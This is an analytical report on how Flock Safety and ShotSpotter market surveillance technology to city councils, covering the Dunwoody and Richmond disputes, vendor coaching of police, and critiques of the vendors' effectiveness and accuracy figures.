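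A network as mature as Dunwoody's probably shows a buyer more than the buyer's own contract would provide. Flock Safety's *Dunwoody GA PD*, the department's public transparency page, lists 424 cameras, of which only about a fifth are plate readers. Many of the others belong to businesses and homeowners' associations that chose to connect them. A town that signed for three plate readers, as Melrose did, would get similar software with three cameras of its own and whatever its neighbours shared. Dunwoody may also have had features that other customers couldn't yet buy, since Flock was using partner cities to show products still in development. All this is an inference, because the accounts of the Dunwoody demonstrations don't identify the agencies that watched or what they bought. A careful salesperson could also have explained the difference.

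Flock defends its use of live networks as realistic. Thomas argues that the company has to test its software in real conditions, and that other agencies and businesses need to see how sharing private cameras works. He gives the example of Tesla's Cybertruck, which looked so unusual that Flock had to build a new algorithm to recognise it. A live network does show a buyer the delays and poor pictures that a simulation might hide. In *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, H.C. van Pelt, who writes for Have I Been Flocked, replies that Flock could train software to recognise a new truck with labelled pictures, and that neither developers nor sales staff need a police account. The objection is stronger for sales than for testing, because Flock could build a demonstration site with cameras at its own offices and volunteers in front of them, and a buyer would lose little.

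### What the access logs recorded

Jason Hunyar, a resident who had never attended a council meeting before 2026, made the demonstrations public. He filed dozens of records requests, and one produced a log of activity on the city's Flock network from January 2025 to March 2026. He published parts of the log in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*

On July 23, 2025, a business development manager for Flock's 911 products opened four of the community centre's cameras within 54 seconds. They showed a baseball field, a clock tower, a gym and the main pool. The log has no further activity by this employee for three and a half hours. On September 30, a Flock vice president opened only one camera, in the gymnastics room.

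Hunyar described this as spying, but the log doesn't show why anyone was watching. It records when a user opens a camera but not when they close it, so a three-hour gap between entries could mean the user watched for ten seconds or for three hours. It also doesn't show who else was on the call. Opening four cameras in quick succession is consistent with a sales tour, though the single view of the gymnastics room fits that explanation less well. Hunyar later removed some other entries from the post after receiving evidence that they were for police work, which shows how easily a list of camera names alone can mislead.

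Some of the reported numbers are also wrong. Hunyar counted 185 times that the vice president viewed live or recorded footage from cameras anywhere in the city, but van Pelt reports 185 views for the community centre alone.

Flock confirmed the access, but a spokesperson told the reporter for 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, "No one is spying on children in parks." The company pointed out that residents could check its employees' activity only because its system logs it. Thomas wrote that the employees had the city's explicit permission and that strangers were now calling them predators for doing their jobs. Mayor Lynn Deutsch told the council that the sales team had been demonstrating the system to another police agency that did not yet use the service in question, according to van Pelt in *Transcript for Dunwoody, GA, Council Meeting (2026-04-13)*.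 No evidence has emerged that either employee had an improper motive.

The claim of permission is harder to support. Thomas refers to a "demo partner agreement" with the city, but *Flock VP Watched Recordings From A Playground Camera 38 Times* (Hunyar, 2026) reports that the city says no such agreement exists. Both statements might be true if an official agreed by phone or email, but then the council would have had no document to review, and nobody could say which cameras the permission covered.

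Even a signed agreement with the city would not show that the community centre had consented to the use of its cameras in a sales call. According to Thomas, police can view a private camera only if its owner allows it, for "crime-solving and security purposes". A sales call to another police department is a different purpose. The city may also have had little in writing from the camera owners. The city clerk's office told a requester that it had no template agreement for people who connect their cameras to the police system, according to MuckRock's *GORA Request*, an exchange on a website that publishes records requests.

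At the time of the demonstrations, Flock stated in its FAQ that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", 404 Media reports. Any police chief who watched a salesperson open cameras in Dunwoody had seen that this was untrue for at least one customer. The chief could have asked whether Flock's staff would have the same access in the next city.

Flock apologised to the community centre and stopped using Dunwoody for demonstrations. It also said it would train employees to hold demonstrations only in "more public locations, like retail parking lots". This moves demonstrations away from children's activities, but prospective buyers will still watch people who don't know they are in a sales presentation.

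### The renewal

The council had already postponed its vote on Flock in February and March by the time Hunyar sent it these findings in April 2026. The delays followed a demonstration in which the YouTuber Benn Jordan showed city leaders how to hack into the camera system, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). Perriam (2018), a sociology thesis on digital demonstrations, uses the phrase "theatre of failure", which fits what Jordan did. A single success proves more in this kind of demonstration than in a sales pitch, because one break-in disproves a claim that outsiders can't get in, while one good search is little evidence of how often searches succeed. The break-in still doesn't show how many cameras have the same weakness.

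On April 13 the council approved a new master agreement with Flock, a year of its 911 software for $15,000 and a second police drone, each by a vote of 6–0. ACPC reports that 13 of the 15 members of the public who spoke opposed Flock, and that the only one in favour was a former mayor, Denis Shortal, who called it "a good system in principle". The crowd chanted "shame" after the vote.

The council's supporters had practical reasons for staying with Flock. Police Chief Mike Carlson told members that his department had been testing the 911 software for several months. The software translated emergency calls and let crime centre staff hear them live, so they could send officers sooner. Deutsch credited Flock's products with reducing crime and noted that the city had already installed many of them. She told AJC the city had never considered leaving the company.

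Deutsch treated the camera access as a problem the city could solve by changing its terms with Flock and its own policies. Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reports that she says the new agreement rules out demonstrations on the city's cameras, though van Pelt says it doesn't bar Flock from the city's account. One resident complained to the council that both of the mayor's proposed remedies assumed the city would keep Flock: "You would think the second option would be not moving forward."

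The manager who opened the pool camera in July 2025 sold the 911 software that the council bought the following April. If the mayor was right about the purpose of those sessions, Flock may have been using Dunwoody to sell the software elsewhere months before the council voted on it. A buyer would have seen it running in a real police department and might have assumed that the city had chosen and paid for it.

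In September 2026 the Dunwoody police gave reporters their own demonstration. According to WSB-TV's *How does Flock work?* (2026), Sergeant Michael Cheek said that officers must check an alert against a national crime database before stopping a car, and that the system blocks any investigative search without a case number. Officers who use a product daily can answer questions that a salesperson can't, but they also choose what to show. Requiring a case number only ensures that an officer enters something. The department needs audits to check whether the number belongs to a real case, and Major Patrick Krieg, who heads the crime centre, said it conducts them.

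The city's lawyers told council members in April that they would have to approve funding for the agreement every fiscal year, so the council will keep returning to the subject. *Dunwoody City Council passes 2027 budget amid citizen AI concerns* (Cobbs, 2026) reports that the council passed the 2027 budget 6–1 amid debate over trail locations and AI surveillance.

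## How vendors and police frame the case for a council

A demonstration may convince a police department, but most council members hear the case for a product from their own police chief. Flock Safety's *How to Speak to City Councils About Public Safety Technology* is a short guide with the company's advice on making that case. It accompanies a webinar Flock held for police in May 2026. 404 Media's *'Own the Narrative'* described the guide as leaked, although Flock also has a public web page for it, dated July 23. The guide is only one vendor's advice, and it isn't evidence of how many departments follow it. An activist who has watched council meetings around the country told 404 Media that police presentations often use the same techniques.

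### Flock's advice to police

Flock advises police to brief the city manager early and to meet council members before the vote, so that members don't first hear about the programme during public comment. A private briefing lets members ask basic questions about a technical subject without an audience. But they then come to the meeting having already heard the department's explanation, and residents can't correct claims they didn't hear. Residents may also have little time to make their own case, like the 404 Media reporter who had three minutes in Irmo.

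Denver council member Sarah Parady made one such briefing easier to check. She met Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, on July 29, 2025, and three days later her aide sent notes of the meeting to people who knew the technology well and asked for feedback (Ives (2025), in *Denver Flock surveillance update*). One entry described the extension of Flock's contract until October as "likely due to city budget cycle". The extension's price was just under the city's $500,000 threshold for a council vote, and a recipient who knew this could have suggested avoiding a vote as another possible reason.

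Flock recommends that departments spend less of the council meeting on what the technology can do and more on the policies that govern it, such as who may search the data and how long the city keeps it. Jamie Hudson, a Flock strategist with decades of experience in law enforcement, tells departments not to avoid the charge of mass surveillance. Hudson advises them to explain the safeguards instead of debating the term, because "you're not going to convince opponents that it's not".

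Discussing rules for the cameras makes sense because a council can vote on whether to keep images for 30 days or 14, while people who agree on every fact about a camera network can still disagree about whether it is mass surveillance. But a discussion of how to run the cameras assumes that the city will have them. A resident who objects to the police recording every passing driver is told about audits, which would satisfy only someone who had already accepted the recording. Sarah Hamid of EFF told 404 Media that Flock's script keeps officials focused on accountability "in the abstract" and away from documented abuses. Councils also need to hear about capabilities because they can't write a rule for a function they don't know exists.

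Flock wants police to show their safeguards as well as describe them, for example by opening the audit log in front of the council. Its main example is Oakland, where officials did this before a 7–1 vote in favour. Members can then see what the system records about each search, which a written policy can't show. But this demonstration has the same limits as a rehearsed plate search. It doesn't show whether anyone reads the log or whether some kinds of access never appear in it. A member could ask how many searches the department reviewed last year and how many of them broke the rules.

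When council members ask about the price, Flock suggests comparing it with the cost of unsolved crime. Max Weinstein, the company's director of public trust and technology, points out that one recovered vehicle can be worth more than a camera costs in a year. He also refers police to CrimeGrade, which estimates what crime costs each household. This comparison can help a council that has considered only the price of the cameras.

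Comparing the price of cameras with the cost of all crime is misleading. Suppose crime costs a town of 10,000 households $2,000 per household each year, or $20 million in total. Forty cameras at $3,000 each would cost $120,000, or 0.6 percent of that sum, and would look cheap even if they didn't help solve any crimes. Council members need an estimate of how much of the $20 million the cameras would save, and whether another detective would save more. Recovering a stolen car doesn't directly repay the city, because the car's value goes to its owner or an insurer.

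Flock considers local results the most persuasive. It cites Everett, Washington, where police credit the system with supporting more than 250 arrests. Local cases are more useful to a council than national ones because members can question the officers involved. But a council can't tell from that total how many of the arrests depended on the cameras.

The company's own presentations follow similar advice. In slides for Houston officials in October 2025, Flock Safety (2025) reported that the city's police had used its technology to recover $7.4 million worth of stolen vehicles. It also credited the council with a "direct impact" on the programme through members' discretionary funds, so members were hearing about the success of a programme they had helped fund. The slides then described Flock's national impact, including the arrest of a serial killer from Los Angeles. To judge the $7.4 million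 figure, a member would need to know the value of all the vehicles stolen in those years and how many the police recovered before they had the cameras.

Weinstein recommends answering questions about data sharing by saying simply that the customer owns and controls the data. This addresses a reasonable fear that the company will sell it. But a council can't learn from this answer who can search the data, because that depends on settings the police may not understand.

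### Richmond, California

Richmond, a city on San Francisco Bay, bought 30 Flock plate readers in February 2023 for $249,600 over three years. Later amendments added 70 more, along with drones and other cameras, according to the local news site Richmondside (2026). In November 2025 the police chief, Timothy Simmons, learned that a national search feature had made the city's plate data available to agencies across the country. This violated state law and the policy of Richmond, which limits cooperation with immigration enforcement. Simmons turned the plate readers off. Police said they had no evidence that any outside agency had used the data.

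The feature had been on from early 2023 until February 2025. Sources close to the department told Richmondside that Flock notified a civilian employee in that final month, and that the employee immediately had it disabled and told a supervisor. The supervisor apparently retired without passing this on. The city therefore shares the blame for the delay after February 2025, but not for the previous two years, when nobody there seems to have understood the setting. Simmons told the council that his department had spent an "inordinate amount of time" making sure its network was closed, and that the audit tools on its transparency portal had not revealed the problem. Showing that portal at a council meeting would have reassured members while the data were exposed.

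Flock's guide presents Richmond as a success. It says police leaders avoided "generalized claims about effectiveness" and presented two and a half years of local results, including 274 arrests and 259 recovered vehicles. The council then voted 4–3 to turn the cameras back on. Richmondside reports the same figures and vote. The figures also match the police chief's presentation, which covered April 18, 2023 to November 19, 2025, according to Contra Costa News (2026).

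The guide is much less reliable on why the council voted as it did. Flock attributes the result to "a clear connection between governance, accountability, and measurable public safety outcomes". But two of the four members who voted yes, Soheila Bana and Doria Robinson, had said at the meeting that they did not trust the company. Robinson, then vice mayor, found its failure to mention the search feature "deeply offensive". Grandview Independent's *Richmond council votes to reinstate Flock Safety license plate readers* describes her vote as decisive. It reports her reasoning that neighbouring cities already had the cameras, so switching them off in Richmond gave little protection to residents who travelled and might attract criminals.

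Bana said she believed in "guardrailing and a good contract", whatever the company's character. This is closer to Flock's emphasis on governance, although she wanted the guardrails to constrain Flock itself. Jamelia Brown agreed more fully with the company's case. She thought the cameras helped an understaffed department solve crimes faster, and noted that Flock had scored 295 out of 300 points in the city's competition. Cesar Zepeda asked what it would take to change vendors, and Simmons estimated $350,000 and 12 to 14 months.

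The extension the four approved was also more limited than a reader of the guide might assume. It lasted only until December 31, 2026, and the city was to negotiate a $290,000 penalty for each unauthorised sharing of data. The city had already invited other vendors to compete for a replacement contract. On the losing side, Mayor Eduardo Martinez said he was not against plate readers, and Sue Wilson was open to using another company's cameras. Much of the disagreement was about whether the city could trust Flock, so a list of arrests could not resolve it.

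Simmons also made a broader claim about the cameras' effectiveness, telling the council that vehicle thefts had risen about 33 percent since they were turned off. He was comparing 172 thefts in the first two months of 2026 with 129 in the same months of 2025. Richmondside also reported the counts for earlier winters.

| December to February | Vehicle thefts | Flock plate readers |
|---|---:|---|
| 2021–22 | 305 | Not yet installed |
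| 2022–23 | 251 | Not yet installed |
| 2023–24 | 335 | On |
| 2024–25 | 213 | On |
| 2025–26 | 256 | Off |

Over the full winter the increase was 20 percent, and the highest count came in a winter when the cameras were on. Wilson objected that thefts had already risen from 68 in November 2024 to 103 in November 2025, although the system ran for most of that month. She told Simmons, "you can't just cherry-pick the month", and asked for a proper statistical analysis.

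The chief made his most powerful argument at the first hearing, on March 3, when he described a missing girl whose phone showed that she was in Richmond with a suspected trafficker. With the system running, he said, "we would know exactly where that car is right now". A plate reader records a car only as it passes, so the cameras could have given police a recent and possibly valuable sighting, but not necessarily the car's current location. That distinction was easy to miss in a meeting about a girl in danger. When the council ran out of time that night, Brown used the last minute to criticise colleagues who had refused to continue the next morning while the girl was still missing.

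Six months after the vote, the council still wanted better evidence. KQED's *Richmond Could Be the Latest Bay Area City to Leave Flock Safety* reported in September that members were due to vote on a $12 million contract with a different plate-reader company. *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes* (Umanzor, 2026) reports that they delayed approval and that city staff are to compile data from the Flock cameras for review. Police warned that the delay could leave them without working cameras by the end of the year. Two months earlier, Flock had published its account of a council persuaded by measurable outcomes.

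### Who makes the case

A police chief is usually a more convincing advocate than a salesperson because the chief works for the city and knows its crimes. 404 Media has watched many meetings at which a chief speaks in favour of Flock and then introduces a company employee to present the product. This is useful if each speaks about what they know, but a council that trusts the chief may also trust claims about the vendor's software. Wilson made this distinction when she told Simmons that she trusted him as a leader of police officers but "not as a data security expert".

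In its guide, Flock Safety invites police chiefs to book a "council preparation call", in which the company reviews their presentation, local policies and the concerns they expect to hear. *How to Speak to City Councils*, the company's page for the May webinar, also offers an "objection-handling playbook". The call can correct technical mistakes before a chief repeats them in public, but it can also make a vendor's sales argument sound like independent advice from the city's own staff. Council members can guard against this by asking whether the vendor reviewed the presentation and what it changed.

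Jonathan Paz, a former city councillor in Waltham, Massachusetts, represented Flock at public hearings as a government affairs manager. He had heard about the job at a conference for city officials. In 404 Media's *Former Flock Employee Speaks Out*, he calls police departments "the best people to sell the product" because they recommend it to one another. He also recalls attending a county board's discussion of a multimillion-dollar deal in Florida in case anyone questioned it, though the board was unlikely to do so much because the sheriff was presenting it.

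He had ready answers to most objections. He could tell people worried about privacy that the city owned the data, that the cameras did not use face recognition, or that their phones already tracked them. Civil rights concerns were harder to answer. When board members of colour asked how he could guarantee that cameras in their neighbourhoods would not further criminalise residents, he said that Flock placed cameras at entry points and on busy roads, and that the board could adopt a strong policy, but neither answer guaranteed anything about whom the police would stop.

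Paz says he believed he was giving councils the best information available. He repeatedly asked inside the company whether it worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and was told it did not. Flock later acknowledged a pilot with federal authorities. If his account is right, even an honest representative can mislead a council, because representatives also rely on the company for their information. Paz is now running for Congress and campaigns against Flock, so he has reasons to portray his former employer harshly. But his description of the job is broadly consistent with the company's own recruiting. Flock Safety's job advertisement *Public Affairs Manager, Southern California* listed an existing network of relationships in the region as a "strong plus" and included observing council testimony in the new employee's first month.

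Vendors can also hire people who already hold influence in local government. Ulises Cabrera worked for Flock while he was mayor of Moreno Valley, California. His *Statement of Economic Interests* (Cabrera, 2025) reports income from the company for 2024 and lists his position as "External Affairs". By early January 2025 he had sued Flock, alleging that supervisors had pressured him to misuse his office for its benefit, according to S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance. Whether or not the allegation is true, he had a conflict of interest. A mayor on a vendor's payroll has a personal stake in the vendor's success, and other officials may find it hard to tell in which role he is speaking. The disclosure form was also a slow safeguard, since he filed it on April 2, 2025, almost three months after S.T.O.P. commented on the lawsuit.

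In San Diego, Jeffrey Jordon, a police captain who helped select Flock for the city's surveillance system, later went to work for the company, as Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025) reports. His move gives the council a reason to examine how the evaluators reached their decision, though it doesn't show that he chose Flock to get a job. Council members had already asked how the contract was secured.

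Members of the public can also have undisclosed ties, or be accused of having them. Edward Escobar, an activist from outside Richmond, spoke there in favour of the cameras. When a Spanish-language radio station asked him whether Flock paid him, he said "they do pay me for my time". Flock's representative, Lily Ho, told the council that the company was not paying him, and Escobar declined to discuss it with Richmondside. Cities could reduce such disputes by asking every speaker to declare any payment from a vendor or campaign group.

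### The case for preparing

Flock can reasonably defend its coaching because councils ask about retention, access and audits, and a chief who can't answer wastes their time. The company told 404 Media that its public affairs staff have attended hundreds of council meetings and town halls, where they answer residents' questions. Flock spokesperson Trevor Chandler said the May webinar contained no new or secret information, though the company had refused to admit a reporter from The Oaklandside, Richmondside's sister publication.

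Some of the guide's advice would also make councils better informed. It encourages police to publish their policies and tell elected officials about problems before anyone else discovers them. Simmons switched off a system he valued and later explained the failure in public. He told residents that their concerns about surveillance "deserve respect" and recommended that the council review the whole programme again before the end of the year.

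Critics prepare as well. Before the March 3 hearing in Richmond, a pro-camera group and the reform group Reimagine Richmond both emailed supporters asking them to come and speak. The ACLU of Indiana urges residents to oppose new plate readers and to join a "movement" to end existing contracts. In Berkeley, the city's police oversight board sent the council a letter about its concerns with the company (Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Flock Safety* (2026)). Campaigners choose their examples as selectively as salespeople do. Neither a story about an officer who stalked a former partner nor one about a child rescued with the help of cameras shows how often such cases occur.

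Campaigners and police don't have equal access to the council. A campaigner speaks openly as an opponent, usually for a few minutes, while a police chief advises the council as a member of the city's staff and can brief its members weeks earlier. If the vendor has shaped that advice, members may mistake a repeat of the company's case for an independent expert's view.

### How officials weigh evidence

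Researchers have tested how officials respond to evidence, but not in decisions about surveillance. The closest experiment to a council briefing took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Attending made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used them.

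A single short presentation can therefore change what a government does. A costly camera contract might be harder to sell, because the letters were cheap, simple and well supported by research, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. The experiment can't show that the research itself persuaded the mayors, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. If so, a confident presentation with weak evidence could have a similar effect.

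In another experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials to predict the effect of a programme for young children and then showed some of them the results of a real study. Officials changed their estimates more when the study was large, though probably less than they should have. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at uncertainty. They surveyed government officials, development staff and researchers, including 162 people at workshops run by two development banks. Participants gave their expectations for a programme, saw new results and then revised their estimates. Vivalt and Coville compared the revisions with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to precise results:

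new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of result)

Suppose a council member expects cameras to cut car theft by 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A small pilot reports a cut of 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variances are 25 and 225, so k, the weight given to the pilot, is 0.1, and the member should now expect a cut of 7 percent. A member who treats the two estimates as equally reliable would use a k of 0.5 and expect 15 percent.

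Participants in the study paid too little attention to how precise the results were and responded more to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than Bayes' rule would justify, and to be too sure of it. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the officials, so expertise alone may not solve the problem. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that their officials favoured good news, although they could not measure this precisely. The evidence that officials underestimate uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too optimistic.

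The way a presenter reports a result can somewhat affect how people judge it. Vivalt and Coville's participants took better account of precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a statistical range. This suggests a reason for councils to ask for counts along with percentages. A member who hears "thefts rose from 129 to 172" has more to question than one who hears "thefts rose 33 percent", and can more easily ask about other years.

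Neither team tested a vivid story against a statistic, so their results can't show how much the story of the missing girl in Richmond influenced anyone's vote. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a demonstration on a purchase vote either. Comparing cities that saw a demonstration with cities that didn't would be misleading, because vendors demonstrate products mainly to cities that are already interested, and officials there also hear from their police chief and residents. A purchasing association could adapt the Brazilian design by randomly choosing which member cities receive independent test results before the vendor's demonstration and which see only the demonstration. Comparing their later votes would show whether the test results changed decisions. Measuring the effect of the demonstration itself would require some cities to vote without seeing one.

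## The effectiveness figures vendors present

A figure is useful to a council if it helps members estimate what would have happened without the product. A count of arrests or a fall in crime shows only what happened while the product was running. Vendors and police often present such figures alone, since fairly estimating what would have happened otherwise takes time, data from other places and some statistical skill.

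### Arrests and crime rates need a comparison

Two police departments could each report 100 arrests "connected to" their plate readers even if the cameras played very different roles. In one city, detectives might have already known every suspect's name and searched for the plate only to confirm where the car had been. The cameras would then have added no arrests, though they might have strengthened some cases in court. In the other city, the cameras might have supplied the only lead in all 100 cases. Richmond's 274 arrests could fall anywhere between these extremes.

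An auditor could narrow the range by reading the case files and noting how detectives first identified each suspect. If a camera supplied the first lead in 30 cases, the number of added arrests is probably much closer to 30 than to 100. It could even be below 30, because witnesses might later have identified some of those suspects without the camera.

Crime rates need a comparison with other places. In this invented example, a city installs cameras and car thefts fall by a fifth.

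| | Thefts in the year before | Thefts in the year after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City with cameras | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Similar cities without cameras | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |

Suppose a vendor reports that thefts in a city fell 20 percent, from 1,000 to 800, after it installed cameras. If thefts also fell 20 percent in cities without cameras, the cameras appear to have had no effect. If thefts in those cities fell only 10 percent, the city could have expected about 900 thefts without cameras, and the cameras might explain the remaining drop of 100.

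To make this comparison, an analyst chooses cities similar in size and crime problems to the one that bought cameras, then checks that thefts in all of them rose and fell together before the cameras arrived. If they did, the analyst applies the other cities' change in thefts to the buying city's starting figure and subtracts the actual result. The estimate can still be wrong if the city hired more detectives in the month the cameras arrived. Cities also tend to buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year often follows regardless of what they buy.

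Tulsa, Oklahoma, pays Flock nearly $700,000 a year. Car thefts there have fallen recently, but The Frontier reports that the decline began in 2021, before the city installed the cameras. Critics' figures need the same scrutiny. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reports that Atlanta's clearance rates, the shares of reported crimes that police solve, did not meaningfully improve while the number of cameras grew eightfold. This is evidence against any claim of a dramatic improvement, but the rates might have fallen without the cameras, and only a comparison with similar cities could show whether they would have.

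### Flock's 10 percent and 70 percent

In February 2024, Flock Safety announced that police were using its technology to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year (*10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology*, 2024).

Flock Safety surveyed its customers between April and June 2023, asking how many crimes they had solved. The company says it left out minor offences and used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to study which features of a department were associated with more solved cases. It then extended the results to all its customers to produce the 700,000 figure. The sample size is unclear, since Police1 reports 123 agencies and Forbes reports 246 customers.

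Regression can't correct flaws in the underlying counts. A crime "solved using" Flock is as ambiguous as an arrest "connected to" it, and the departments that answered may have been the ones with the most success to report. Flock employees carried out the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he would have done things "much differently". He told 404 Media, for *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, that police departments' information was "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis. Six criminal justice academics also found problems with the study, according to Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024). One of the six, Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University, doubted that it would survive peer review.

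Flock Safety's newer survey, *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), estimates that the company's technology helped solve 20 percent of cleared cases in the places that use it. This is a much smaller claim than the earlier 10 percent figure, because it is a share of solved crimes in customers' areas and not of all reported crimes in the country. Flock estimates that its customers' areas have at least 40 percent of national crime. If the share is 40 percent, Flock would have helped solve 2 percent of the country's reported crimes if police in those areas solved a quarter of them, and only 8 percent if they solved them all. The surveys cover different years and may count cases differently, but a council shouldn't rely on the 10 percent claim, which was still on Flock's website in the autumn of 2026.

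Flock explains the new survey's method more fully. Nearly 700 agencies took part, and the 20 percent figure comes from 307 that estimated Flock's share of their solved cases. Flock gave more weight to departments that solve more crimes, so a village would not count as much as a large city, but this weighting does not make the departments' estimates more accurate. Flock calls its national totals "directional estimates" and has asked researchers to criticise the method.

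The claim that crime fell by 70 percent came from San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County that installed Flock's cameras in June 2020. Forbes traced it to a sharp fall in burglaries over five months, which Flock presented as part of a 70 percent fall in all crime.

| San Marino | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Home burglaries, January to May | 32 (2020) | 7 (2021) | −78% |
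| Home burglaries, full year | 60 (2019) | 63 (2023) | +5% |
| Serious crimes, full year | 230 (2019) | 231 (2023) | +0.4% |

With so few burglaries, the arrest or departure of one group of burglars could account for most of the five-month fall. The full-year figures show that the fall didn't last, but that doesn't prove the cameras were useless, because burglary might have risen further without them. John Incontro, the town's police chief, said the cameras had helped his officers find suspects and rule out false leads. He also admitted that the 70 percent claim was inaccurate and said he needed to talk to the vendor's marketing staff.

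Forbes found similar problems elsewhere. Flock credited its cameras with a 43 percent fall in crime in a neighbourhood of Dayton, Ohio, between 2018 and 2020, but the cameras arrived only in March 2020. Crime there fell 28 percent from 2019 to 2020, a period that included the first months of the pandemic. In Fort Worth, Texas, Flock advertised a 22 percent fall in violent crime in one neighbourhood. When Forbes pointed out that crime across the city had risen by 5 percent between 2021 and 2023, Flock's Josh Thomas blamed "black swan events" such as the pandemic. The pandemic may have contributed to that rise, but it could also have caused some of the falls that Flock credited to its cameras.

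Thomas told Forbes that Flock did not claim other cities would see San Marino's results, and that its case studies only showed how different communities used the technology. Yet officials in Nebraska, Missouri and California had used Flock's crime-reduction claims to promote the cameras locally. In Whitewater, Wisconsin, former resident Fletcher Crone challenged both the 10 and 70 percent figures in a letter to the council. Flock's written reply included a list of news stories about arrests, missing people and falling crime. One described a 39 percent drop in property crime in Rancho Mirage, California, but its headline credited a larger police presence as well as technology.

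### Independent studies of plate readers

The best evidence for plate readers is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists who used to be police officers. They summarise it in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Flock gave them the month each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera. They compared crime in those agencies' areas with crime in about 1,800 others, though Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* gives the number of comparison areas as 3,108. Because the agencies started at different times, a single national event is less likely to explain the result.

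Vehicle thefts fell by about 11 percent in the year after the cameras arrived, compared with the other places. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which Mourtgos and Adams take as a sign that the cameras caused the drop. But a police campaign against car thieves would also leave other property crime largely unchanged, and they acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of such a campaign. Clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16 percent, but that rise began before the cameras were switched on. The increase is also small in absolute terms, since police cleared only 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts nationally in 2023, and a 16 percent increase would bring that to about 9.5 percent.

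The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although recovered cars typically came back about six hours sooner. In Flock's survey, 42 percent of the agencies that answered this question said its technology was involved in recovering at least half the stolen vehicles in their area. Both findings can be true if most of those cars would have been recovered anyway. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) presents the company's survey as consistent with the paper but leaves out the result on recovery rates, though it does mention that arrests were already rising. Flock says it did not fund the research or influence its findings.

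According to Flock, the fall in thefts was concentrated in places with the most car theft beforehand. A council in a suburb with little car theft should therefore expect a fall of less than 11 percent. The paper did not examine violent crime, so it can't support claims that cameras reduce shootings or robberies.

Earlier research is less encouraging. Two randomised trials more than a decade ago found no fall in car theft, but they tested plate readers mounted on patrol cars, which pass a street only occasionally. A 2019 study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, at first suggested that police were solving more car thefts and robberies. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that wants police to get warrants for plate searches, notes that the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences between cases. A 2025 study of Atlantic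 City, New Jersey, found declines in shootings, car theft and property crime after the camera network expanded, but the city had started another crime programme the same month, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two.

Together, these studies make a modest reduction in car theft plausible where theft is common, but they provide little support for a large fall in overall crime.

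### How a gunshot detection guarantee counts errors

Gunshot detection vendors make claims about accuracy as well as crime. SoundThinking advertises that ShotSpotter is 97 percent accurate and has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned, put the accuracy rate at 97.69 percent for 2019 to 2021. But the figure depends on customers reporting possible errors, and SoundThinking then decides whether an error occurred. An officer who finds an empty street can't prove that the noise was a firework, and may see no reason to report an error.

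New York's contract has a stricter target, but it also excludes false alarms. Since 2022, ShotSpotter has had to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in its coverage area, with exceptions for silenced and small-calibre weapons. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives the formula:

score = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

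A shooting counts as missed only if the police learn of it another way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol. A false alarm counts as a published alert and so raises the score. In February 2022, for example, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 others. Its score was 105 out of 135, or 78 percent. If it had also sent police 165 alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 270 out of 300, or 90 percent. There is no sign that the company did this, and it could lose a customer by sending so many false alarms.

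In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) called this target a "90% accuracy rate" and said that no other customer had one as strict. If ShotSpotter misses the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough. ShotSpotter missed the target in Manhattan in 8 months of 2022, but met it in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023.

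The auditors then looked at what officers had found when they responded to alerts in June 2023.

| Result of the police response | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

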